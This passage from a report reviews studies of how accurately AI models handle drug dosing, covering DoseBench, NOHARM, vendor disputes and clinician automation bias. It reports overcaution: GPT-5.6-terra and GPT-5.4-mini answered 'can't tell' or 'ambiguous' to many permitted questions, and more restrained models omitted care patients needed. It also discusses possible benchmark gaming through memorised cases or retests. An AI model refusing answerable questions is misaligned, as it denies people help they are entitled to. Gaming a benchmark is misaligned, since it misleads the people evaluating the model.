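GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many forbidden doses. GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, mostly erred by being too cautious. Of the 114 forbidden doses, it rejected 55 and approved 17, and for most of the other 42 it answered that it couldn't tell. That answer is less likely than an approval to lead to an overdose. The same caution made the model less useful to people who could safely take more, since it approved only 38 of the 74 permitted doses.

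Even so, approving 17 forbidden doses out of 114 is a poor result for a recent model on rules short enough to print on a medicine box. Part of the reason is probably that the team turned off reasoning in both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, and asked every model for one or two sentences of explanation before its decision. A question with several earlier doses takes more steps than that to work out. Someone who asks a chatbot with reasoning switched on may well get better answers.

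Repeating the questions wouldn't have exposed many of the errors. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, so when it was wrong, it usually made the same error on every attempt. On a ten-point scale, its average confidence was 9.2 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong.

### Giving the models a label or a checklist

Kousar and Hu also tested two simple remedies. The first was a sheet of facts from the drug labels. It raised the accuracy of all eight models, with GPT-5.6-terra improving from 54.8% to 67.0%. But it didn't reduce that model's approvals of forbidden doses, and six of the eight models became worse at noticing that a detail was missing. A likely reason is that a model given a rule tends to apply it even when the question leaves out a necessary detail, such as the time of the last dose.

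The other remedy was a reminder to check the strength, the earlier doses, the time since the last one, the 24-hour total and any missing information. It contained no facts about the drugs. With the reminder, all eight models approved fewer forbidden doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, because it answered "ambiguous" to almost everything, but for the same reason it got only 31 of the 188 answerable questions right.

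With both aids together, GPT-5.6-terra approved 12.3% of forbidden doses and answered 62.2% of all questions correctly. As in the potassium study, the model was more accurate with a reference but still made many errors in applying the rules.

Ordinary software didn't do better. The team wrote a simple program that searched each question for the drug, dose and timing, then applied the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Most of the failures came from timing, which people describe in many ways. A more careful program would do better.

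DoseBench measures whether an answer follows the label, but some violations are much more harmful than others. Taking 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol four times a day exceeds the product's daily limit of 3,000 mg but not the general adult maximum of 4,000 mg. The benchmark counts approving that plan as the same error as approving 2,000 mg at once. It also assumes a healthy adult unless the question mentions an illness, and it covers only two drugs. The Reddit posts are real, but the team selected them, so they don't show how often people ask each type of question.

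### Dose statements that count as risk

In the October 2026 paper on medical fine-tuning (extra training on medical text), Doshi also measured what models tell patients about doses. Doshi tested six small open models, three with medical training and three without, on 200 real patient questions. Three other AI models checked each answer for six kinds of risky language, including explicit doses, and rated the severity of each from 0 to 5 according to what could happen if the patient acted on it.

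All three medically trained models scored lower for doses than the general models they were paired with, though BioMistral's difference was small and could be due to chance. Average severity was 0.125 lower for Med42 than for Llama-3.1, and 0.169 lower for OpenBioLLM than for Phi-3.5-mini. Medical training is the obvious explanation only for Med42 and BioMistral, because OpenBioLLM was not built from Phi-3.5-mini and is about twice its size.

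The judges never checked whether a dose was right, so a lower score doesn't mean that the doses were more accurate. A correct instruction to take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours adds to the score, while a vague answer with no numbers adds nothing. Med42 and OpenBioLLM may simply have said less about doses, which could make patients safer or leave them to guess how much to take.

Doshi also found almost no relationship between the overall risk scores and a measure of factual error. An evaluator who checks only facts can therefore miss answers that would lead a patient to do something harmful. The two medically trained models that had learned mainly from biomedical papers and similar text also made more overconfident statements than their counterparts, which is risky when nobody has checked the dose.

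### Tests of older models

Much of the evidence cited against AI dosing comes from models that few doctors now use. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* describes an early comparison of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard on drug doses. ChatGPT-4 scored highest, at 83.77%, with results that varied by disease and organ system.

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, published in November 2025, reported life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of regimens, depending on the model. The researchers had run the tests two years earlier, in autumn 2023, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

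Each model was given seven invented intensive-care patients and asked for an updated list of medicines. Seven critical-care pharmacists, who didn't know which model had written which list, marked every drug as one to continue or stop. They also recorded whether each list contained at least one life-threatening recommendation.

The 16.3% figure for GPT-4 is a share of ratings, not regimens. Seven pharmacists each rated the seven regimens the model wrote, one per patient, and 8 of those 49 ratings reported a life-threatening recommendation. The 8 ratings concerned three of the seven patients. For Claude 2, there were 28 such ratings, with at least one for every patient. If one pharmacist's rating is enough to count a regimen as life-threatening, the rates are 43% for GPT-4 and 100% for Claude 2.

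The pharmacists also disagreed with one another. Three GPT-4 regimens worried at least one pharmacist, but pharmacists reported a threat to life in only 8 of their 21 ratings of those regimens. In the other ratings, they may have missed the danger or expected staff to catch it. The researchers let each pharmacist decide what counted as a threat to life.

The study's count of medication errors is even less specific to doses. For GPT-4, pharmacists counted a median of 29 errors across the seven regimens. About 19 were possible improvements, such as replacing a twice-daily drug with a once-daily one, and about 7 were drugs the patient had no reason to take. The median number of overt errors was 1 for GPT-4 and 4 for Claude 2, so models differed greatly even within a single year. It would be unreasonable to apply these rates to a 2026 model.

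### Where the models did well

Harp, writing in the medical digest JournalFeed, summarises a 2025 comparison of language models and 101 paediatric nurses on the same nine questions about doses for children. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 got all nine right, while the nurses averaged 93.14%. The models took between 16 and 75 seconds, and the nurses took 27 minutes on average.

Nine questions are too few to prove much, since a model that gets 28% of such questions wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly. The comparison with the nurses is more informative because they took the same test and made mistakes. As Harp points out, the nurses would probably make more on a noisy ward, and the models might do worse on messier cases.

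The result conflicts less with the potassium study than it first seems to. A dosing problem for a child usually gives the weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the liquid, and the nurse or model has to combine them. For example, a 12 kg child who needs 15 mg/kg of acetaminophen should get 180 mg, or about 5.6 mL of a liquid that contains 32 mg per mL. A potassium case also requires someone to decide which facts matter and how far the usual rule applies, and models are much worse at this than at combining given numbers.

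Models have also done well at checking other people's prescriptions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) tested 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025, and the leading ones matched or beat licensed pharmacists on some tasks. The tasks covered more than doses, but prescription review is similar to what a dose verification tool does.

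*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, with primary care doctors on 600 medication questions. When the doctors could read the relevant drug labels and AMIE could search drug references, the doctors got 67.4% of the easier questions right and AMIE got 73.8%. Google built AMIE and ran the comparison, so this isn't an independent result, and the questions weren't only about doses. But the doctors' score matters for interpreting the other studies. If doctors get a third of the easier questions wrong with the label open, a model's score of 65% on a different test may not be worse than a doctor's. The potassium study, DoseBench and RxEval didn't have a group of doctors answer their questions under the same conditions as the models.

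Human reviewers have also given recent models good ratings. A revised version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) includes GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from the same family as the one in DoseBench. Two reviewers rated four models' answers for 12 patient profiles without knowing which model had written each one. With access to reference documents, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.54 to 4.83 out of 5 on the five criteria.

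Those scores look far better than the 54.8% on DoseBench, but they come from a different task, in which reviewers rated how well the model judged whether a proposed medicine suited the patient. The test also covered only five medicines. Together, the two tests suggest that a 2026 model can discuss a prescription sensibly but still misapply a simple limit when it has to answer quickly.

### Why the error rates can't be averaged

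| Study | Models | Cases and grading | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don’t stop the heart* | GPT-5-Chat | 20 cases, three runs each, against a clinician panel | 45% accurate, 65% with dosing principles | Outside clinicians often disagreed with the answers |
| Hambrick and colleagues | Six free chatbots from 2025 | 3 cases, six users, against the literature | 28% to 94% agreement | Very few cases, all unusually hard |
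| Suppan and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Gemini 1.0 | 10 cases, against the team's own rules | ChatGPT unsafe in 9 of 10 | Only 4 of 10 by actual weight |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 models | 1,547 questions, against doctors' real orders | Best model exactly right 46.10% of the time | No separate score for doses |
| Kousar and Hu | Eight models, including GPT-5.6-terra | 230 questions, against US labels | 44.8% to 62.2% accurate | Two drugs, with reasoning off in the newest models |
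| Doshi | Six small open models | 200 questions, with AI judges | Two medical models scored lower for risky dose statements | Judges didn't check whether doses were right |
| *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | 7 cases, with seven pharmacists | Threat to life in 16.3% to 57.1% of ratings | Models from 2023 |
| Paediatric nurse comparison (Harp) | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 | 9 calculations | 100%, against 93.14% for nurses | Too few questions to detect rare errors |
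| *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* | AMIE | 282 easier questions, with references open | 73.8%, against 67.4% for doctors | Google tested its own system |
| *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* | GPT-5.6 Luna and three others | 12 profiles, with two reviewers | GPT-5.6 Luna rated 4.54 to 4.83 out of 5 | Ratings of suitability, not a count of wrong doses |

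These results can't be usefully combined into one figure for how often AI gets a dose wrong. The potassium study found errors in 55% of answers without the principles, and the paediatric comparison found none. Their average, 27.5%, is far too high for a simple calculation and far too low for a difficult potassium case. Weighting the studies by size wouldn't help, because RxEval's 1,547 questions would dominate the result, and they don't measure doses separately.

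The studies also differ in what they count as one error. Suppose a model recommends the right dose of enoxaparin for the 82-year-old with a leg clot but omits a blood test she needs. The error rate for that reply would be 0% if researchers scored only the dose and 20% if they scored five parts of the plan, as in the potassium study. It would be 100% under exact-match scoring, where omitting one necessary order makes the whole answer wrong.

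Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, because every model gets the same questions and is marked the same way. In these comparisons, supplying the dosing rules raised GPT-5-Chat's accuracy by 20 percentage points and improved all eight models in DoseBench. Newer models didn't always score higher overall, but GPT-5.6-terra approved far fewer forbidden doses than GPT-4o-mini did.

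To estimate how often doctors receive a wrong dose, researchers would need a random sample of the dosing questions doctors actually ask, with answers from the products they use. None of these studies has one. RxEval starts from real hospital records, but it uses only selected decisions and turns them into multiple-choice questions. OpenEvidence and Doximity have suitable data, since doctors type questions into both companies' products every day.

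## Are specialised clinical AI tools safer than general-use models?

Doximity's dosing study supports the wider claim that AI built for medicine is safer than AI built for general use. Mullie (2026) made that case in July in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, citing a benchmark in which, he wrote, specialised clinical systems "consistently outperformed" general-purpose models. The benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), comes from ARISE, a research group led by physicians from Stanford and Harvard. It scores advice on whole cases, so doses are only part of what it measures.

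### How NOHARM works

Primary care doctors can send a specialist a written question about a patient instead of arranging a visit. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 test cases from such questions, ten in each of ten specialties. They started with 16,399 consultations at Stanford Health Care, picked ones with enough detail and changed facts that could identify the patient. They kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved it. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tests.

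In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next infusion is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. Checking the dose would probably not reveal the problem with Gemini's plan, because giving her the drug again is dangerous at any dose.

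To build the answer key, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations in each case. The models produced 17,278 recommendations, and the team merged duplicates to leave 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three experts rated each recommendation from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's scores. The rating combines whether the benefit outweighs the harm with how severe the harm could be.

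| Experts' score | Meaning | Mistake the AI can make | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate, severe harm if left out | Omission | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate, moderate harm if left out | Omission | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate, mild harm if left out | Omission | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None that counts as harm | ⅓ |
| 3 | Inappropriate, mild harm if done | Commission | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate, moderate harm if done | Commission | 8 |
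| 1 | Inappropriate, severe harm if done | Commission | 24 |

An error of omission leaves out something the patient needs, and an error of commission recommends something harmful. The main score is an F1 score, like the one in RxEval, but with these weights:

precision = weight of appropriate options recommended ÷ weight of all listed options recommended

recall = weight of appropriate options recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate options

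For a patient with a simple urinary infection, for example, the experts might rate the right antibiotic 9, a urine test 8, advice on when to come back 7 and an opioid painkiller 2. A model that recommends the antibiotic, the test and the opioid would have a precision of 32/40, a recall of 32/33 and an F1 of 88%. A model that recommends only the test and the advice would have perfect precision because it suggests nothing harmful, but it would leave the infection untreated, so its recall would be 9/33 and its F1 43%.

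The severity weights are partly arbitrary. The researchers chose them because they kept the ranking of models stable, so they don't measure how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. Language models grade the answers by matching each one to the list of options. On 1,410 decisions that three physicians also graded, the grading models agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

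### Results for models, tools and physicians

In the July 2026 version of the study, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error, depending on the system. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that never recommends anything, and its rate was 37%. Even the worst system was therefore safer than inaction, at least for patients whose doctors had already decided they needed a specialist's opinion.

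The four clinical AI tools had the lowest severe error rates. As a group, they also had a higher F1 than four general-use models: the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open-weight model. Some of the gap comes from how people phrase their requests. When the prompt asked for complete recommendations, the general-use models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools stayed ahead. The clinical tools also lost less accuracy when the details of a case changed.

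This is good evidence for Mullie's claim, but it doesn't show why the clinical tools did better. Wu and colleagues used the general-use models through programming interfaces, probably without web search, so part of the clinical tools' lead may come from looking things up. General-use models also did better when a second model reviewed the first one's advice.

Mullie attributes Doximity's performance partly to physician review through PeerCheck. NOHARM gives little support for that explanation, since it found no statistically significant difference in severe error rates among the four clinical tools, only one of which has PeerCheck.

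The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians in the US. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two with only conventional references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource, including clinical AI tools. Physicians scored modestly higher with access to AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included them all, their plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's.

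That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the physicians. A doctor who writes "start the antibiotic" may give the usual advice about side effects in person, but NOHARM counts advice missing from the written plan as an omission. However, the instructions did ask for complete plans, and the models got nearly identical instructions. The trial also can't show whether doctors make safer decisions with a clinical tool than with a chatbot, because the researchers assigned only GPT-5.4. When physicians chose their own resources, only some of the resources were associated with better scores, and the physicians who chose those may already have been more skilled.

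### Mostly errors of omission

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Many reports still give 76.6%, the figure from the first version of the study, published in December 2025. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, applied that figure to Doximity Ask and OpenEvidence, which weren't in the first version. The researchers had approached seven companies for that version, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health had suitable access and agreed to take part.

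| | December 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
| Systems compared | 31 | 20 general-use models and 4 clinical tools in the main analysis |
| Main score | Average of safety, completeness and restraint | Severity-weighted F1 |
| Omissions | 76.6% of harmful errors | More than 80% of severe errors |

Omissions are the larger problem in both versions. The systems, the tests and the scoring all changed between them, so the rise from 76.6% to more than 80% doesn't mean that AI has become more likely to leave things out.

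Caution can make a model less safe. The first version measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. OpenAI's models tended to score high on restraint but lower on safety, because models that recommended less also left out more of what patients needed. Models that recommended almost everything also did badly, so the safest models were in between. When the researchers told GPT-5 to show less restraint, its safety score rose.

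Eric Topol, a cardiologist, told Lazarus that errors of omission need to be as close to zero as possible. He is connected to Doximity as co-chair of PeerCheck, but the worry is reasonable. A doctor can look up a dose that seems odd, but is much less likely to notice that an answer left out a blood test.

### Several companies in first place

On 15 July, Doximity announced that Ask had ranked first among all AI systems on the study's "real-world clinical sample". Less than two weeks later, AMBOSS, a German publisher of medical reference material, reported in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its own assistant, LiSA, had come first, ahead of Ask and OpenEvidence. AMBOSS had also claimed first place on the original version, in *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety*.

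AMBOSS used the main automated test, which included all 1,100 cases and variants. On that test, LiSA had the highest F1, at 86.15%, and the lowest severe error rate, at 2.9%. Doximity's "real-world clinical sample" is almost certainly a smaller test, in which the researchers entered the 100 original cases into various products by hand in April and May. Doximity argues that this part of the study is closest to how physicians use the tools. This is reasonable, since doctors type into an app rather than use a programming interface.

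But Wu and colleagues call the hand tests exploratory and warn that the results may underestimate how good a product is now. Every product they tested both ways scored lower by hand, perhaps partly because the automated tests came later. The automated test is the better basis for a claim to be the safest clinical AI.

Doximity's announcement is also unclear about which rivals its comparison covers. The text refers to all systems evaluated, but according to a note to editors, the chart shows the top US models. When Doximity published its quarterly results in August, Tangney called Ask "the top-performing U.S.-based model". A ranking of US products leaves out AMBOSS.

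AMBOSS's lead is less certain than the reported figures suggest. Variants of the same case tend to produce the same errors, so the 1,100 tests provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. AMBOSS's measured rate of 2.9% is therefore compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Ask's 4.8% error rate, which Fierce Healthcare reported in August and which probably also comes from NOHARM, is well within that range. A hospital would have little reason to prefer one of these tools to the other based on severe errors alone.

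OpenEvidence (2026) also reported coming first. It announced on 20 July that physicians who could use any resource had chosen OpenEvidence more often than ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other external AI chatbots combined. This measures popularity, which depends on habit, price and reputation as well as accuracy.

In November, Medscape, a medical news and education company, reported that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on the new version, above the best published rival score of 86.2%. By then, 30 of the original 100 cases had been public for months, along with their answer keys. If Medscape ran the test itself on the public cases, it used only those 30, and its developers could have read the answers beforehand. A score on the private cases would be much stronger evidence.

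### OpenEvidence's objections

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, disputed Doximity's result. He told Lazarus that a rigorous study wouldn't let AI systems "with perfect memories" ask to take a test again. He suspected the method would fail peer review and pointed out that the study hadn't been through it.

The complaint about a second test has some basis. Wu and colleagues disclose that one system was being updated when they tested it by hand, and that they repeated the test on request. They published both results. They don't name the system in that note, but Nadler was presumably referring to Doximity's.

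Repeating the test is defensible if an update had temporarily broken the product, since no doctor would be using the broken version a week later. The risk is that the company keeps the questions from the first attempt and improves its answers to them. To check for memorised answers, Wu and colleagues gave one model the public cases and their answers, and trained another on them. Both models then did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the competing systems showed that pattern.

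That check doesn't fully resolve Nadler's objection. A company whose product had already taken the hand test would have received all 100 original questions, public and private, so studying them would have raised its scores on both sets without creating a gap between them. The company would still not have had the experts' ratings, which would have made cheating harder but not impossible. Using new cases for the second attempt would have ruled this out. This doesn't affect the finding that clinical tools did better than general-use models, because that finding is based on the automated tests.

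OpenEvidence's point about peer review is weaker because the company had promoted a finding from the same study nine days before Lazarus's article appeared. In a July news report reposted as *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), Nadler also described a larger conflict "between academia and doctors", with academics trying to regain power over the tools that physicians use. *DAILY NEWS CLIP* adds that companies can use independent results to attack each other, which fairly describes what happened with NOHARM.

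Wu, one of the researchers, is a paid consultant for several companies, including Google DeepMind, and two of the senior authors consult for Google. Any bias from these ties would more likely have favoured Google's general-use models than the clinical tools that beat them.

Doximity has since changed its account of the result. Mullie's July post named OpenEvidence among the systems that Ask outperformed. Phull's version, dated 19 October, uses nearly the same text but leaves OpenEvidence out. The next day, Hughes reported that the two companies had settled their lawsuits, so the edit may be connected to the settlement.

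### What NOHARM can tell us about doses

NOHARM includes medication options with exact doses, such as the antibiotic nitrofurantoin at 100 mg twice a day for five days. But it has no separate error rate for doses, and its scoring is not very sensitive to them.

A model gets half credit for recommending the right drug with a different dose or duration. In the urinary infection example, a model that made all three appropriate recommendations but got the antibiotic's dose wrong would have a recall of 21/33, or 64%. A dose of 50 mg would get the same score as a clearly more dangerous overdose of 1,000 mg, unless the experts' list included the overdose as a harmful option.

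Precision has a similar gap because it counts only recommendations that match a listed option. A model could recommend an absurd dose of an irrelevant drug without losing precision if the list didn't include it. Eight language models wrote the original options, so the list covers many typical model mistakes, but it can't include every wrong number.

The researchers also recalculated the scores several times, leaving out a different type of recommendation each time. Leaving out medication recommendations made little difference to the ranking, so the ranking can't establish which system is best at dosing. A hospital pharmacist can learn very little from AMBOSS's or Doximity's lead about how well either system doses enoxaparin.

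The choice of cases also matters. They come from outpatient consultations, and most are puzzling but not urgent. Many of the most dangerous dosing decisions are made in hospital, where staff give potassium through a drip or adjust antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys.

NOHARM is more useful for assessing the decisions around a dose. It can penalise a model for starting a drug without a necessary blood test, or for continuing one that the patient should stop, as in the melanoma case. A test that only compares numbers with a drug label would miss both errors.

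### Studies that point in different directions

Another 2026 study reached the opposite conclusion about specialised tools. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a Nature Medicine study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which advanced versions of the general-use models ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did better on medical questions than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and irreparable methodological flaws.

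The difference in results has a lot to do with how each study graded answers. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a commentary from a vendor in the same market, contrasts the Nature Medicine study with Real-POCQi, which favoured OpenEvidence. In the Nature Medicine study, 12 clinicians graded answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and OpenEvidence's weakness was clarity. In Real-POCQi, 149 physicians graded answers to questions in their own specialties, and the criteria included source quality and how easily readers could verify the sources, which gives a tool built around citations an advantage.

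The studies tested different generations of models. The Nature Medicine researchers used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while Real-POCQi included GPT-5.5. iatroX also argues that each study took its questions from a source that suited one side, because people ask chatbots and medical search engines different things.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence's advice on how urgently patients need care and found that it tended to err on the side of caution. They compared its safety with earlier findings on ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of true emergencies. OpenEvidence's caution is reassuring for triage but may not apply to drug dosing, where a cautious error could mean too small a dose of an antibiotic or an anticoagulant.

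NOHARM covers more clinical tools than the Nature Medicine study and weighs errors by the harm they could do, so it deserves more weight on safety. Based on its results, the best clinical tools are likely to give safer advice overall than a general-use model without search. But Spichak notes a lack of real-world data, which a benchmark can't provide, on whether either kind of AI improves patient outcomes.

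### The Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence

A specialised tool can still get a dose badly wrong. Jessica Bergsbaken, a pharmacist who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and four colleagues reviewed the published research on OpenEvidence and then asked it specific questions about drug treatment. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* on practical uses of AI. It was out by mid-June 2026, when Wisconsin's health science librarians congratulated a member who had worked on it (WHSLA, *Article of Interest*, 2026), and the university publicised it in September.

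According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, OpenEvidence made mistakes when recommending doses of a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use AI tools alongside other resources, not "in a silo".

WHSLA singles out the errors in summarising sources, which it says earlier research had largely overlooked. These errors matter because citations are the main safeguard that a tool like OpenEvidence offers. For example, patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that was not necessarily the one in the study, often start on 800 to 1,600 mg a day for one to three weeks, while the label's usual long-term dose is 400 mg a day. If a tool took the starting dose from a sound source and recommended it for long-term use, the patient would get two to four times the usual dose.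 A doctor who checked only that the source existed would miss the error.

The Wisconsin researchers chose their questions to probe for weaknesses, so their findings can't show how often OpenEvidence gets doses wrong. The findings are compatible with its good results in the kidney study by Hambrick and colleagues, since a tool can be the best of six on average and still give a dangerous answer. The Wisconsin study didn't find that general-use models would have done better on the same questions, and it doesn't support switching to one.

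The study weakens the idea that building a tool for medicine solves the dosing problem, since medical sources and citations did not prevent the wrong dose. A separate dose check might have prevented it.

On 8 September, the day the university publicised the errors, OpenEvidence announced three new models for US clinicians. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company's Darwin model was the first to score 100% on MedQA. The RxEval results suggest, though, that a high MedQA score is weak evidence of how well a model handles medication orders. Putting the Wisconsin questions to the new models would be a quicker and more relevant test of whether OpenEvidence had fixed these mistakes.

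## What stops a wrong AI dose from reaching a patient?

For the 82-year-old woman with a leg clot, enoxaparin 60 mg every 12 hours would be twice the label's daily dose for someone with her kidney function. If a chatbot recommended that dose in a hospital, the doctor, the ordering software, a pharmacist and a nurse would each have a chance to catch the mistake, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose at home may have nobody to check the answer.

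### In a hospital or clinic

The doctor is the first check, but this error is hard to spot because the dose is standard for a 60 kg patient with healthy kidneys. A doctor who had to ask for the dose also has little to compare it with.

If the doctor orders the wrong dose, the hospital's software may flag it. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues analysed a test in which US hospitals enter dangerous orders for invented patients (*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, 2020). In 2018 the average hospital's software caught 65.6% of them. It caught 85.6% of basic problems, such as allergies, but only 46.1% of those that required more context, such as a laboratory result. The enoxaparin error is one of these harder problems, because the dose is wrong only given the patient's creatinine. Even when an alert appears, the doctor may dismiss it because of alert fatigue.

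A hospital pharmacist can look up the patient's creatinine and phone the doctor. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, traced 334 errors at two Boston hospitals. Staff caught 48% of doctors' ordering errors, but only 2% of the errors made when a nurse gave the drug. The percentages are out of date because the study predates electronic ordering at most hospitals, but there are still fewer people left to catch an error made close to the bedside.

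Pharmacists outside hospitals often can't see blood results. In 2016 the Chicago Tribune took prescriptions for dangerous drug pairs to 255 pharmacies, and 52% dispensed them without a warning. Pharmacy software can detect a dangerous pair from the prescriptions alone, so a dose that is wrong only because of a blood result would probably get through more often.

Many hospital nurses scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), Poon, Keohane and colleagues found that scanning reduced non-timing administration errors from 11.5% to 6.8% of doses. But the scanner compares the syringe with the order, and here it would accept a 60 mg syringe because that matches the wrong order. Nurses can also check the dose themselves, though in a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), only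 9% of nurses working alone noticed a wrong weight-based dose, compared with 33% of pairs.

If the software, the pharmacist and the nurse each missed half of all wrong doses, and their misses were independent, one wrong order in eight would reach the patient. Tangney's figures imply about nine serious errors per 1,000 answers. At that rate, if doctors ordered every dose the AI recommended, about one of those nine would reach a patient. The true number could be higher because the misses aren't independent. A dose that looks ordinary to the pharmacist will usually look ordinary to the nurse too, and each may assume that someone else has checked it.

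### At home

Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen can check the answer against the packet, if they think to read it. When answering without help, every model in DoseBench approved some over-the-counter doses that the label forbids. For a prescription drug, the patient can also check the dose on the pharmacy's label, and may be able to reach a pharmacist by phone.

People made serious dosing mistakes at home long before chatbots. US poison centres recorded 67,603 medication errors with serious outcomes outside healthcare facilities from 2000 to 2012, and the annual rate roughly doubled over that period (Hodges, Spiller and colleagues, 2018). The count includes only errors that someone noticed and reported. A chatbot could prevent some errors by explaining a confusing label and cause others by approving an unsafe dose, but there are no good figures on which effect is larger.

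A clinician can also send a wrong AI dose directly to a patient. Doximity lets eligible users send text that Ask has written, including patient instructions, by secure text message or fax. If those instructions contain the wrong dose of an over-the-counter painkiller, the clinician's reading is the only professional check, because no order passes through hospital software or a pharmacy.

### Do clinicians notice wrong AI advice?

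Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

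| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Doctors might do better with doses because they can check a dose against the drug's label, and radiologists have no equivalent reference for a mammogram. But checking takes time, and after 40 correct answers in a row, a doctor has less reason to check the next one.

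*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an older experiment that is closer to dosing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios in a simulated ordering system. In simple scenarios, correct alerts reduced the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points, compared with having no alert software. When the alert software failed to flag the error, the share who missed it was 33 points higher than without the software. Students also accepted 66% of false alarms in those scenarios.

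The participants were students, and the software wasn't a language model. Still, the result matters for DoseCheck, because doctors may take the lack of a warning as approval. A wrong dose that DoseCheck fails to flag could therefore be more dangerous than the same dose from a chatbot whose answers nobody expects to be checked.

More recent trials have used language models, though mostly for diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had first completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received only correct advice. Training therefore didn't remove the problem, although part of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than following bad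 advice, since both groups had AI.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice made professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong answer. This supports the worry of Hambrick and colleagues that equations make bad antibiotic doses more convincing.

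Some evidence, though, suggests that doctors don't copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs of copying. They couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' treatment plans didn't differ significantly. However, the researchers didn't plant wrong doses, so the trial can't show how often doctors would have caught them.

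### When the FDA treats dosing software as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of the law's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January. The law firm Cooley also discusses the criteria in its commentary *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

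| Criterion for exemption | A tool that gives doctors an enoxaparin dose |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Usually meets it, since the tool uses the creatinine result and not the laboratory machine's raw signal |
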